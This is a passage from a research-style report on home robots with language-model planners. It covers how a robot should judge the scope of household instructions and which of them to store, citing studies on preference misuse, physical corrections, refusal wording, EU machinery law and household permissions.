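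The best method, which gave GPT-4 two passes over the profile, picked exactly the right set of instructions 68.5% of the time and got 46% of the final commands fully right. Even when given the correct instructions, GPT-4 got only 58.5% of the commands right, so selection explains only part of the difficulty. In conflict cases, like Ruth asking for all the lights off when a stored rule keeps the hall light on, the two-pass method got 34% right, compared with 70% when GPT-4 had the correct instructions.

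The model is old, but the test was also easier than a home in one respect. Its irrelevant instructions came from unrelated subjects, such as flights in a conversation about restaurants. In Ruth's kitchen, most of the irrelevant instructions will also be about the kitchen.

Later studies looked at rules that models apply where they shouldn't. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave models a user's stored preferences, such as a humorous tone or bold formatting, and asked them to write to a tax agent, a bank or a landlord's screening company. Human annotators had marked which preferences suited each letter, keeping only clear cases. One model explained a tenant's rental history in the voice of a comedian. The table shows how often the four largest models applied preferences, first with an ordinary memory prompt and then with an added instruction to use only preferences that suited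 the task.

| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | With the added instruction | Suitable preferences applied | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 13% | 89% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 41% | 88% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 14% | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 22% | 87% | 87% |

All the models could recall every preference when asked, so memory was not the problem. In the two model families where the researchers compared results with and without step-by-step reasoning, the reasoning made the models apply more preferences, both suitable and unsuitable. The added instruction is easy to include and clearly worth having, though most of these models still applied one in five or one in eight of the unsuitable preferences.

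Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) got worse results in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, even though their prompts told the models to judge whether each memory applied. In their example, a user with a stored preference for strong rhythms asks for something to fall asleep to, and the assistant suggests fast tracks. When the right choice was to ignore a preference, people did so 86% of the time, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-V3, 28% for GPT-4.1, 12% for GPT-5 and 6% for the small Qwen2.5-7B. With several preferences to judge at once, people got all of them right in 73% of cases and the models in 2–6%.

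The two studies' results probably differ because a joke is obviously out of place in a letter to the tax office, whereas music with a strong rhythm can still seem to fit a request for music. Household rules are more like the music example. Feng and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but their figures show this pattern only among the three larger models, because the smallest model does worst of all.

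Their remedy is to have the model consider how the user would have phrased the request under each possible intention:

chance of an intention, given the request and the memory ∝ chance of this wording, given that intention and the memory × chance of that intention, given the memory

Suppose Ruth's file records that she loves brass bands, and she asks for "something to help me sleep". From her tastes alone, the robot might put the chance that she wants brass at 0.7 and quiet music at 0.3. But she would hardly mention sleep if she wanted brass, so the robot puts the chance of that wording at 0.02 if she wants brass and 0.5 if she wants quiet music. Multiplying each pair gives 0.014 and 0.15, which makes quiet music about 91% likely. This method raised the accuracy of judging intentions by about 35% and fixed nearly 80% of a set of bad answers from a commercial assistant.

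A designer can also make the judgement easier by saving the conditions with the rule. A profile line like "shelf: no pans" doesn't record whether the rule is about heat, so the planner has to infer this each time. If the line also has fields for the object, its state, the place and the reason, the planner can do most of the check by comparing them with what the camera shows.

### Learning from a push

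People also correct robots by hand. If the robot carries a cup too high, Ruth may push its arm down. A push has no words, so its scope is even harder to judge, but researchers have worked out in some detail how a robot can detect when it has not understood a push.

A common method describes each planned movement by a few measured features, such as the cup's distance from the table. Each feature has a weight, and the robot plans the movement with the lowest weighted total. When someone pushes the arm, the robot estimates the movement the person wanted and adjusts each weight:

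new weight = old weight − α × (feature of the pushed movement − feature of the planned movement)

Here α sets the size of the learning step. The formula assumes that every push is meant to correct a feature on the robot's list. If Ruth is turning the cup upright and the robot has no feature for the cup's angle, her hand will still move the arm a little closer to the table or farther from it. The robot then learns a preference about height that she does not have.

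Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, add an estimate of how well the robot's features explain the push. They assume that people don't waste effort. The robot works out the smallest push that would have changed its features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push:

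β = *k* / [2λ(‖*u*‖² − ‖*u*₀‖²)]

In this formula, *u* is the actual push, *u*₀ is the smallest push with the same effect on the robot's features, *k* is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ measures how much people mind the effort. If Ruth pushed straight towards the table, the two pushes are nearly equal and β is large. If most of her effort had no effect on the features, β is small, and she probably wanted something else.

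The robot turns β into a probability using recorded pushes for which the experimenters knew what the person was correcting. It then scales the learning step:

new weight = old weight − α × *s* × (feature of the pushed movement − feature of the planned movement)

*s* = *G*₁ / (*G*₁ + *G*₀)

*G*₁ is the probability that the features can explain the push, given β, multiplied by how likely the observed change in features would be in that case. *G*₀ is the same product for the case where the features cannot explain the push. The robot makes the ordinary update when *s* is 1 and learns nothing when *s* is 0.

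A small invented example has one feature, distance from the table, and two push directions, so *k* is 2. We set λ to 1 and α to 0.1, and let one unit of downward push lower the cup by one unit. We assume values for *s*, which in practice depend on the recorded pushes.

| | Ruth wants the cup lower | Ruth wants the cup upright |
|---|---|---|
| Push down, push sideways | 3, 0.5 | 1, 3 |
| Actual effort, ‖*u*‖² | 9.25 | 10 |
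| Least effort for the same lowering, ‖*u*₀‖² | 9 | 1 |
| β | 4 | 0.11 |
| *s* (assumed) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Rise in the weight on staying low | 0.285 | 0.005 |
| Rise with the ordinary update | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The robot's arm gives way during both of the user's pushes. The robot learns almost as much as before from the push it can explain, but only a twentieth as much from the one it can't. It therefore obeys when she corrects the cup's angle by hand, but stores little of that correction as a preference.

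Bobu and colleagues tested the method with 12 people aged 18 to 30, most with a technical background, and a seven-jointed robot arm carrying a cup. The arm carried the cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in two others. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Every participant used both the ordinary update and the new one, in random order and without knowing how either worked. The experimenters showed participants the faulty movement and the one to teach, so that everyone had the same goal.

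When the robot lacked the feature, its movements ended up significantly closer to the goal with the new method (*p* = 0.001), and its weights changed less (*p* = 0.0025). When it had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly on either measure. Participants also reported less unwanted learning with the new method (*p* = 0.0046), but their ratings of how well the robot completed the task and understood them did not differ significantly.

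The method keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson but doesn't teach it the right one, so Ruth will have to straighten the cup again next time. It can also fail when two features coincide. In a related experiment, people guided the arm to keep a cup away from their bodies, a feature that was not on the robot's list. Some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop, which was on the list, and the robot inferred from these paths, with high confidence, that the laptop was what mattered.

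Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to grow as robots can represent more preferences, because some preference will then fit almost any single correction. A robot that uses a language model is an extreme case, since it can state a plausible rule for nearly anything Ruth does. Fitting one event is therefore weak evidence that a rule is correct, and the robot needs several different events to rule out the wrong rules.

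### Spoken feedback that spreads too far

*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) studied the same problem with verbal feedback, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." A model that receives this in its prompt may drop emojis elsewhere. The paper's method, C3PO, uses GPT-4 to write requests the feedback applies to, and others that look related but fall outside its scope. It adds unrelated requests, then trains the model to change its answers to the first group and keep its old answers to the rest.

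A user's preference for bare code in reply to Python questions applies to "Write a basic Queue class in Python." The question "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" mentions Python but falls just outside the preference's scope.

The researchers tested 100 pieces of feedback on a small model, Mistral 7B. In the table below, the first column shows how well the model followed the feedback where it applied, with higher scores being better. The second column shows how much the model's behaviour changed where it should have stayed the same.

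| Method | Follows feedback where it applies | Changes where it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Asking the model to reason about scope made it apply feedback too widely less often, but also made it ignore much of the feedback it should have followed. C3PO balances the two better, but in a home robot it would store Ruth's preferences in the model's weights instead of a profile she can read. The invented requests are useful even without training. Before saving a draft rule, a robot can generate a few situations just outside its scope and check that the rule doesn't apply to them.

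### Starting narrow and widening on evidence

These results support storing the narrowest rule that explains the instruction and widening it only if there is more evidence for a wider one. The steps for the hot pan are as follows.

1. **Write down the parts.** The robot records the action, the object and its state, the place, the speaker, the time and any reason given. The camera supplies what "that" and "there" referred to.
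2. **Keep any breadth the speaker stated.** "Never put anything hot on wood" is already a wide rule, and the robot should store it as it stands. Where Ruth left a part open, the robot keeps a condition only if it could plausibly be her reason. Heat could be, but the fact that it was Tuesday could not. This gives "don't put this pan on this shelf while it is hot". Without this test, the narrowest rule would cover only that one moment and never apply again.
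3. **Try the rule on near cases.** It should allow the same pan on the shelf once it is cold, and a hot pan on the steel hob. A hot casserole on the shelf remains an open case.
4. **Handle open cases by what a mistake would cost.** As with unclear duration, the robot asks first only if a mistake could do real damage. A robot that has stored "no grapefruit" on a doctor's advice should ask before it pours grapefruit juice.
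5. **Widen one part at a time.** If Ruth also objects to the casserole, the rule grows to cover all hot dishes, but still only on this shelf. The robot's own caution doesn't count as evidence. Extending the rule to what the robot does for Pavel is a separate matter, because it depends on who may set rules for whom.

This procedure requires more repetition than guessing the wide rule at once. Suppose the kitchen has four dishes that get hot and three wooden surfaces, and Ruth wants all 12 combinations covered. A robot that guessed the wide rule would need one instruction, and one that never generalised would need 12. Under the procedure she speaks three times, once about the pan on the shelf, once about a second dish and once about a second surface. The robot can replace either of the later remarks with a question.

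If she cares only about that one shelf, she speaks twice, and the robot keeps using the other two surfaces. If the robot had guessed the wide rule, it would have stopped putting hot dishes on them, and she might never have found out why. If she finds two further remarks too many, she can state the wide rule at the start, and in the second step the robot will store it as she said it.

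## Instructions that nobody should be able to make permanent

Ruth often burns her toast. One morning she tells the robot, "From now on, when the smoke alarm goes off while I'm cooking, silence it." The instruction passes both of the earlier checks, because she means it to last and it is clear what it covers. The robot still shouldn't store it. When Ruth asks at breakfast, she is in the kitchen and can see that the smoke comes from the toaster, but a stored rule would also silence the alarm if she fell asleep one evening with a pan on the cooker.

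Most bad rules show themselves sooner or later. The hall light stays on, somebody gets annoyed, and the robot drops the rule. A few rules take away whatever would have exposed the mistake, so they can do harm for as long as the robot keeps them. They fall into five classes:

- rules that switch off a protective function
- rules that restrict another adult's movement, contact, food, medicine or information
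- rules that have the robot watch people without their knowledge
- consent given in advance for someone else
- rules that block their own withdrawal

This list is the report's own synthesis and does not appear in any law or standard. EU machinery law supports the classes of instructions on protective functions and withdrawal. The classes on restriction and monitoring are based on definitions of human values from robotics research. The class on advance consent has the weakest support, mainly one example from work on robots that decline commands.

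### When a robot should decline a command

In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) give five conditions that a command should meet before a robot accepts it. The robot must know how to do the task, be physically able to do it, and be free to do it now. Its role must oblige it to obey this speaker, and the action must not violate a norm, for instance by harming someone or needlessly damaging property.

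Few people would dispute the conditions about knowledge, ability and timing. Briggs and colleagues illustrate the condition about roles with a care-home robot that follows a resident to her room when it is supposed to stay in the common area. In another of their examples, a contractor asks for one more plank and the robot tears a board off the neighbour's fence.

These conditions apply to a single command, but a stored rule has to meet them every time it is used. Letting the robot store any instruction and recheck the conditions at each use depends on the robot judging well each time. In tests by Yoon and colleagues, models applied stored preferences where they didn't belong, even when told not to. In the five classes, the robot also lacks evidence for the later check, because the rule itself has removed the warning or the person's chance to object.

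### Switching off a protective function

The robot has protective functions of its own. It might stop whenever a child comes within reach, and Ana might tire of this and say, "You don't need to stop every time Leo runs past." The EU's Machinery Regulation (Council of the EU, 2023) prohibits a robot it covers from adopting this instruction, because neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. A smoke alarm is not part of the robot, so applying the same principle to it is a judgement.

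Refusing to keep Ruth's rule could make things worse. If she has to ask every morning, she may take the battery out herself and have no alarm at all. The robot should therefore reduce the false alarms while leaving the alarm working, for example by storing "open the window before making toast" or "set the toaster lower".

### Restricting another adult

Ana tells the robot, "Don't bring Mum the phone when her sister rings, it only upsets her." Similar rules might cover Ruth's front door, her biscuits or a letter from the bank. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) uses two relevant definitions from earlier research. *Agency* is a person's practical capacity to act on their own beliefs, without the robot constraining or forcing them. *Autonomy* is the freedom to think and decide without imposition or covert influence. This class of instructions covers only limits on adults, since parents routinely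 set such limits for children.

Dementia is the hardest case because a person who walks out on a winter night may die, and the family may well be justified in locking the door. But a spoken instruction to a robot is a poor way to impose that restriction. Whoever decides should know the person's condition, listen to the person, and review the decision as things change. Until such a decision is made, the robot can store rules that help without confining anyone, such as lighting the path or offering to walk along.

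The robot can store a limit that comes with a medicine, such as "No more than four of these tablets a day", once it has checked the label. It should not make Ana's instruction "Only give Mum her painkillers when I say so" permanent, because Ruth's pain relief would then depend on whether Ana answers the phone.

### Watching people without their knowledge

Suppose Ana says, "Look in on Mum every night and tell me how she is, but don't mention it to her." The definition of privacy that Han and colleagues use includes being informed and being free of intrusive or continuous monitoring. It also covers bystanders, so a robot that secretly reports on the flat wrongs Pavel as well as Ana's mother.

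Ana may fear that Ruth would refuse if she knew, and that a fall could then go unnoticed until morning. That danger is real, but secrecy doesn't help the robot detect a fall, and it takes away Ruth's chance to refuse or to suggest something less intrusive, such as having the robot listen for a thud instead of watching her sleep. If Ruth agrees to be monitored, the robot can store that as a rule. If she tends to forget that she agreed, it can remind her each evening.

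### Consent given in advance for someone else

Ana sometimes books a remote operator to guide the robot through a new chore. The operator can presumably see the flat through the robot's cameras, so the robot asks Ruth's permission first. Ana finds this slow and says, "Mum's happy with that, so always say yes for her."

The contractor's plank is the closest example in the literature. Briggs and colleagues suggest that if the contractor had asked for a plank from the fence next door, the robot could have inferred that the neighbour had agreed. That seems generous even for one plank, because the contractor doesn't own the fence. A permanent rule would be much worse, since the robot would apply one person's claim about another's consent to every later plank.

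The robot can ask Ruth once and store her own answer, with any limits she sets, such as "not while I'm getting dressed". This gives the household most of the convenience of letting people speak for each other, which they do constantly and would find exhausting to give up. If Ruth can't make the decision, someone else may have to, which raises the question of who has that authority.

### Rules that block their own withdrawal

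After setting up the robot, Ana adds, "Keep these rules whatever Mum says." The text from the Council of the EU requires that a machine whose behaviour develops by itself can be corrected at all times, so that it stays safe. If a machine needs an emergency stop, the stop must work in every operating mode. These duties concern safety, but there is good reason to extend the principle to every stored rule, because the storage check will sometimes be wrong and its mistakes are tolerable only while somebody can reverse them.

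Some rules need limits on who can withdraw them; otherwise, Leo could cancel his grandmother's rules. These limits are acceptable as long as the person who has to live with a rule can still challenge it. A request such as "don't let me skip my exercises" is different because the speaker wants to restrict herself.

### What the robot may still do once

Most of these instructions have a harmless version for a single occasion.

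| Request for this occasion | What the robot can do |
|---|---|
| Ruth, over burnt toast: "Silence the alarm." | Press the pause button, if it sees toast and no flames |
| Pavel: "Keep Ruth out of the kitchen, there's broken glass." | Warn her and offer to fetch things, but let her past if she insists |
| Ana: "Don't tell Mum about Saturday's party." | Keep quiet until Saturday |
| Ana, by phone: "Is Mum up yet?" | Go and look openly, and tell Ruth who asked |
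| Ana, by phone: "Mum's expecting the physio, let him in." | Announce him to Ruth, and open the door unless she objects |
| Anyone: "Carry on even if I say stop." | Decline, even once |

The Machinery Regulation has a useful model for the smoke alarm. If a machine has to run with a protective device disabled, its hazardous functions may work only under reduced risk and only while someone keeps operating the control. The equivalent in the kitchen is a pause in the alarm that ends by itself after a few minutes, with Ruth in the room throughout.

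A one-off command can also have a lasting effect, even if the robot stores nothing in memory. "Take the battery out of the alarm" is a single action, but the alarm won't work until someone replaces the battery. Moving Ruth's phone to the top shelf has the same kind of effect. The storage check should treat such actions as it would treat the corresponding rule.

Repetition can also make a temporary instruction permanent, because each repeated request makes the robot more confident that the speaker wants a lasting rule. If Ana says "just tonight, no phone calls for Mum" on four evenings, the robot would learn a rule that it would have refused to store on the first evening. It therefore has to check whether a request belongs to one of the five classes before it counts repetitions, and it has to apply the same check to anything a background process writes to memory.

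### Tightening a safety rule and loosening one

"Never give me anything with nuts" and "ignore my nut allergy" are equally clear instructions, but the robot should treat them very differently. By the earlier calculation, a robot that can't ask should store a rule when *p* is above *W*/(*W* + *M*). Here *p* is the chance that a lasting rule would be right, *W* is the harm from wrongly storing it, and *M* is the harm from wrongly leaving it out. The harm values below are invented, with a serious allergic reaction set at 1,000.

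| Instruction | *W* | *M* | Store if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Never give me anything with nuts." | 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| "Always leave the hall light on." | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "Ignore my nut allergy." | 1,000 | 1 | 0.999 |

If the robot wrongly stores the ban on nuts, Ruth goes without walnut cake until she corrects the robot. It should therefore store the ban even if the evidence is very slight, but should be nearly certain before it ignores the allergy.

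Asking helps less than one might expect. Suppose the robot puts *p* at 0.6 and Ruth's answers are right nine times in ten. One "yes" raises *p* to 0.93, a second to 0.992, and only a third takes it past 0.999. This calculation assumes that the three answers are independent, but if Ruth is mistaken about her allergy, she will be mistaken all three times. The robot needs evidence from another source, such as a test result from an allergy clinic.

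That also answers the fair complaint that Ruth knows her own body. She may have outgrown the allergy or been misdiagnosed, and then she should be able to correct the record. "The clinic tested me and I'm not allergic" gives the robot a new fact to check and store. "Ignore my nut allergy" leaves the allergy on record but stops the robot from acting on it. Obeying that even once is no safer than learning it permanently, because a single slice of cake can do all the harm, and nobody in the room can see the danger coming as they could with the toast.

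Adding a restriction to what the robot may do is low-risk only under two conditions. First, the speaker must be restricting only what the robot does for her. Ana's "never give Mum nuts" could be a restriction on another adult. Second, the rule must not block help, and "never open the front door at night" would keep out paramedics as well as burglars.

Cautious rules can also pile up if they are easy to add and hard to remove. The robot should therefore require outside evidence only before removing rules that guard against serious harm. Ruth should be able to cancel her rule against putting hot pans on the shelf just by telling the robot.

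### The case against refusing

Ruth is a competent adult in her own home, and the robot is there to serve her. Adults may smoke, climb ladders and eat badly, and a machine that overrules them for their own good is paternalistic. The definition of autonomy above supports this objection as much as it supports the classes, because it also protects people from imposition by the robot. Norms also differ between cultures, as Briggs and colleagues point out, so a list written by one manufacturer may suit some households badly.

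Theoretical work gives the objection some support. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) showed that people's orders are imperfect guides to what they want, so a robot that acts on its best estimate of their wishes can do better than one that obeys literally. That advantage can disappear when the robot's model of the person is wrong, and the paper suggests erring on the side of obedience.

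These are good reasons to keep the list short and to leave ordinary risk off it. The robot can store "Bring me a cigarette after lunch every day" because it belongs to none of the five classes. But these reasons are weaker against refusing to store an instruction than against refusing to carry it out. Ruth has to put up with the noise if the robot won't silence the alarm this morning, but she only has to ask again tomorrow if it silences the alarm and won't do so automatically.

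This reply doesn't work for everyone. Someone who speaks with great difficulty may find each repetition exhausting, and for that person, refusing to store an instruction comes close to refusing to carry it out. The maker can reduce the effort by adding a button for that one action, but can't remove it.

### How people react when a robot says no

A robot's refusal can change what people do. In an experiment that Briggs and colleagues describe, participants told a small humanoid robot to knock over towers of coloured cans, including a red one it had just finished building. When someone told it to knock down the red tower, the robot protested, showed signs of distress if the person insisted, and complied after three repeated requests. Nearly all participants who still had other towers to knock down turned to those after the first protest. Between a third and a half of participants ended the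 task before the robot complied. Results were similar with a robot that didn't look human and with written protests.

At least half of the participants did not stop early, so a check that allows an instruction to be stored after three requests would not protect anyone from a determined relative. The robot can still choose how to refuse.

Jackson, Wen and Williams, in *Tact in Noncompliance*, tested whether the wording of a robot's refusal should match the seriousness of the request. They showed 58 people videos of a humanoid robot teaching two students the game Battleship. One student leaves the room, and the other asks the robot either to give a hint on how to win or to check whether there is money in the absent student's wallet. The robot replies either with a question, along the lines of "Are you sure you should be asking me that?", or with a rebuke that calls the request wrong. Every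 participant saw all four combinations of request and reply, in varying order, and rated them on scales from 0 to 100.

| | Robot asks a doubtful question | Robot rebukes the student |
|---|---|---|
| **Hint about the game** | About right | Much too harsh, and people liked the robot less |
| **Looking in the wallet** | Perhaps too mild, and too polite | About right |

The evidence in the table varies in strength, measured here as a Bayes factor, which is how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The evidence that the rebuke over the hint was too harsh had a factor of about 89,000, but the evidence that the question about the wallet was too mild had a factor of only 2.7. The fall in liking had a factor of 96, and no other combination lowered liking by a meaningful amount. Jackson and colleagues conclude that a robot should err on the side of mildness, but they tested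 only two requests, with people watching videos. The participants already found the robot too polite and too direct before it refused anything.

This suggests that, in the flat, the robot should tell Ruth something like "I'll silence it now, but I can't do that automatically." If Ana asks for secret reports, the robot can be blunter and say, "I won't watch Ruth without telling her. Shall we ask her?"

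The usual question, "Just today, or every day?", is wrong for the five classes because it offers a permanent option that the robot should refuse. Briggs and colleagues cite evidence that asking for clarification about an improper action, instead of rejecting it, can have a bad influence on the speaker and on bystanders. They also warn against appearing to accept a request and then never carrying it out, as a robot would if it said "OK" to Ana and stored nothing.

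### What the law and standards require

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a page from the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), and Murphy's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* (2026). Until then, the 2006 Machinery Directive remains in force.

Besides banning hazardous changes to settings, the new regulation requires machines with "self-evolving behaviour" to stay within their defined task and movement space. Where software performs a safety function, such a machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. Where relevant, the machine must also tell its operators clearly what it is going to do and why.

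The regulation may not apply to home robots. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment already apply to them. This exclusion clearly covers a food mixer, but it's unclear whether it covers a humanoid that cooks and cleans. Even if the regulation applies, it concerns health and safety, so it usually wouldn't cover a rule that keeps Ruth from talking to her sister.

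The requirements specific to AI come later. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the AI Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves protections uncertain for two years, and that technical standards can't fill the gap because they create no legal rights. The objection has some merit, but the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in other products to the same date, so machinery requirements will apply no later than those rules unless the Commission misses its deadline.

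Makers also have a legal reason to keep learned preferences separate from safety functions. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess machinery in which self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function. A robot that keeps the two separate falls outside that category.

The international standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, is also being revised. The current edition dates from 2014, and in mid-2026 its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was still a final draft awaiting approval. The draft also covers commercial service robots and sets requirements for physical contact between robots and people. Its published scope does not mention what a robot may learn or remember from instructions.

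### Why a prompt is not enough

Because the law covers so little of this, much depends on how the maker builds the refusal. The easiest way is to write it into the planner's prompt, for example "never agree to watch anyone secretly". A test by Han and colleagues casts doubt on whether this works.

RobotValues, a benchmark by Han and colleagues, has 8,707 household scenes, each with a generated image from the robot's viewpoint and about seven possible actions that serve different values. In one, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crying, and the robot can mop the floor or comfort her. The researchers first had ten vision-language models pick the most appropriate action. The models tended to favour safety and accommodating people's routines, and seldom favoured privacy. The researchers consider this worrying because users of home robots have named privacy as an important concern.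 The study did not have people choose among the same actions, so the results don't show how far the models' choices are from what a household would want.

Next, the researchers told each model which value to put first. The models picked a right action 65–80% of the time when this was the value behind their usual choice, but only 13–25% of the time when it was a different value. Random choice would have scored about 20%. A model that repeated its usual choice regardless of the prompt would have scored close to zero, so the prompt did change the models' choices, but seldom in the intended way. Even when a model correctly identified which value an action served, it scored only 16–29%.

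A prompt against secret monitoring requires this kind of override, because it puts Ruth's privacy above accommodating Ana. The models were mostly small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. A larger planner may do better, but much larger models also broke explicit instructions in the tests by Yoon and colleagues. Training helps more than prompting. When Han and colleagues trained one of the small models on their scenes, its score in the conflicting cases rose from 18% to 78%. It still failed more than one time in five, which is too often for a prohibition.

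The maker should therefore put as many of the limits as possible outside the planner. The function that pauses the smoke alarm can accept a duration of up to ten minutes and have no setting for "always". Then neither Ruth's wording nor a mistake by the planner can turn a pause for one breakfast into a permanent rule. The program that writes to memory can refuse any entry that limits access to the stop button.

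Ordinary code can't recognise every case, because "keep an eye on Mum" may be a request for secret surveillance or just kindness. The maker still needs a model for ambiguous instructions like this, preferably a separate one that is given only the proposed rule and information about the people it affects. If that model's output is uncertain, the robot should store nothing and say so.

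## Deciding who may set a rule for whom

Ana tells the robot, "From now on, wake Mum at eight on Sundays, so we can all have breakfast together." She means the instruction to last, its scope is clear, and it belongs to none of the five classes of instruction that nobody should make permanent. But nobody has asked Ruth, who would have to get up.

Most research on personal robots assumes a single user and so doesn't deal with this problem, as Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*. Where a carer's views count, designers usually build them in beforehand. Even systems that expect other people to interfere can assume a single user. *COMMET* (2025) describes a home robot that can run into four kinds of conflict, including a second person trying to command it while it is busy. A language model then looks at five earlier cases and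 picks the response that best fits the user's preferences, so one person's preferences determine how the robot treats everyone else.

### Owner, administrator, resident and affected person

More than one person can have a claim to a home robot. The administrator holds the main account, the *owner* bought the robot or rents it out, and the *residents* live in the home. An *affected person* is anyone whose life a stored rule changes, whether or not that person set it. Someone who lives alone with a robot they bought holds all four roles, so in that home the distinctions matter only when a visitor arrives.

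| Role | In the example household | What the role should let a person decide |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Ana | Whether the robot stays, and which jobs are too likely to damage it |
| Administrator | Ana | Technical settings, such as updates and new accounts |
| Resident | Ruth (Ana and Leo often stay, but don't live there) | How the robot behaves in shared rooms |
| Affected person | Ruth for the Sunday rule, Pavel for a rule about filming the front door | Whether that rule may apply to them |

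If the household rented its robot from Tau Robotics, the owner would be a company that none of them has met.

Smart-home products tend to give most of the power to whoever sets them up. Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021), in *We Just Use What They Give Us*, call the people who introduce new functions "pilot users" and those who live with the result "passenger users". In *Control in Context* (2026), a talk on how people control smart homes, one user reports that his wife can't change a routine he adds in a particular app. Oslo Metropolitan University describes a study of connected homes in which some older participants had received the technology as a gift from their adult children. The university warns that people may be vulnerable if they don't control which devices are in their home or what data these collect. Ruth is in the same position, and her device can also enter her bedroom.

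### Who may set, veto and withdraw a rule

*Vetoing* a rule stops the robot from storing it, and *withdrawing* a rule ends one already in force. The table below proposes who should be able to do what. Under this proposal, the person whose life a rule changes has the strongest claim, and residents have more say over shared rooms than people who come and go.

| | Rules about themselves | Rules about shared rooms | Rules about someone else |
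|---|---|---|---|
| **Adult resident** | Sets and withdraws them alone | Sets them; any other adult resident can veto or withdraw them | Proposes them; the other adult must agree, and can withdraw them at any time |
| **Child** | Sets harmless ones; a parent can veto or withdraw them | Proposes them; an adult resident decides | None |
| **Guest** | Sets them for the length of the stay | Makes requests for the day only | Proposes them; the other adult must agree |
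| **Paid carer** | Sets them for working hours | Proposes them; an adult resident decides | Proposes care routines; the person receiving care must agree, and can withdraw them |

Parents can also set rules for their own children, whether they live in the home or are visiting.

Although Ana pays for the robot and runs its account, in the flat she has a guest's rights, plus a parent's rights over Leo. She can propose the Sunday rule, but the robot should store it only if Ruth agrees. Until then, it can pass on the message that Ana would like her mother at breakfast.

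The table also resolves the case of the hot pan on the wooden shelf. Ruth's rule is about a room in her home, so it should apply when the robot cooks for Pavel too. CarryOn's design would wrongly leave the rule out, because its planner may use only the facts in the file of the person asking. A maker could avoid this mistake by keeping rules about rooms in a household file, which the planner reads no matter who is speaking.

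A rule that mentions only a room can still be a rule about one person. If only Ruth watches television after nine, "Turn the living-room television off at nine" is a rule about Ruth. The robot should therefore consider whose day would change if it followed the rule. If only one person's day would change, that person has to agree.

As Pavel's employer, Ana may have a fair reason to have the robot record when he arrives and leaves, and he can't expect to veto every condition of his job. But he should at least know about such a rule, and the robot can tell him on the first day it applies.

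Illness can also leave a person unable to make their own decisions. Many countries let a court appoint someone to decide for them, or let people name a representative in advance. A robot isn't qualified to judge whether Ruth can still make her own decisions, and it shouldn't take Ana's word for it either. The maker can provide a way to register a representative's authority, backed by documents, for specific matters and with a review date. Even then, if Ruth says no to something that isn't urgent, the robot should stop and call the representative.

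### What people want for partners, children and guests

The most detailed evidence on household permissions comes from research on connected devices. For *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)* (2018), He, Golla and colleagues surveyed 425 people in the United States. Each participant considered one of 22 things a smart home can do, such as playing music or setting a rule for the door lock. They then chose whether each of six people, from a spouse to a neighbour, should be able to use it always, sometimes or never.

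On average across the 22 functions, 93.5% of participants would always let a spouse use a given function, often because they thought partners should be equal. Only 18.1% would always allow a visiting relative, 10.3% a babysitter, 8.3% an eight-year-old child and 0.7% a neighbour. Participants were more permissive about lights and music, which can't do much harm.

The requested action mattered as much as who requested it. On average across the six relationships, a third of participants would never let someone play music through a voice assistant, but 60% would never let them order goods through the same device. He et al. therefore argue for permissions by function instead of by device. They also distinguish single actions from lasting ones, arguing that a babysitter who unlocks the front door from inside poses little risk compared with one who sets a rule to unlock it whenever anybody rings.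 The storage check needs the same distinction, because Pavel may be allowed to have the robot open the door today without being allowed to make that a habit.

For online orders, 74% of participants would sometimes let a 16-year-old buy things, while 95% would never let an eight-year-old. Age influenced more people's answers than any other circumstance in the survey, though He and colleagues think age mostly stood in for responsibility and skill. Many participants would give a young child temporary access under supervision. This supports letting Leo try things while an adult is there and having the robot forget them afterwards.

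The survey is a good source of default settings, and He and colleagues suggest starting new systems with such defaults and adjusting them through a short questionnaire. But the survey asked people to imagine others using their homes and didn't ask what babysitters or children would accept, so it is better evidence of what Ana would want than of what Pavel is owed. Many participants also didn't own such devices, and none of the functions involved a robot that handles people's belongings.

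For *Our business, not the robot's* (2024), Levinson, McKinney and colleagues asked parents and children at a museum workshop about Haru, a small table-top robot from the Honda Research Institute. One question was whether Haru may remember a girl's favourite biscuits. Family members first answered alone and then had to agree on a joint answer. The researchers analysed six families.

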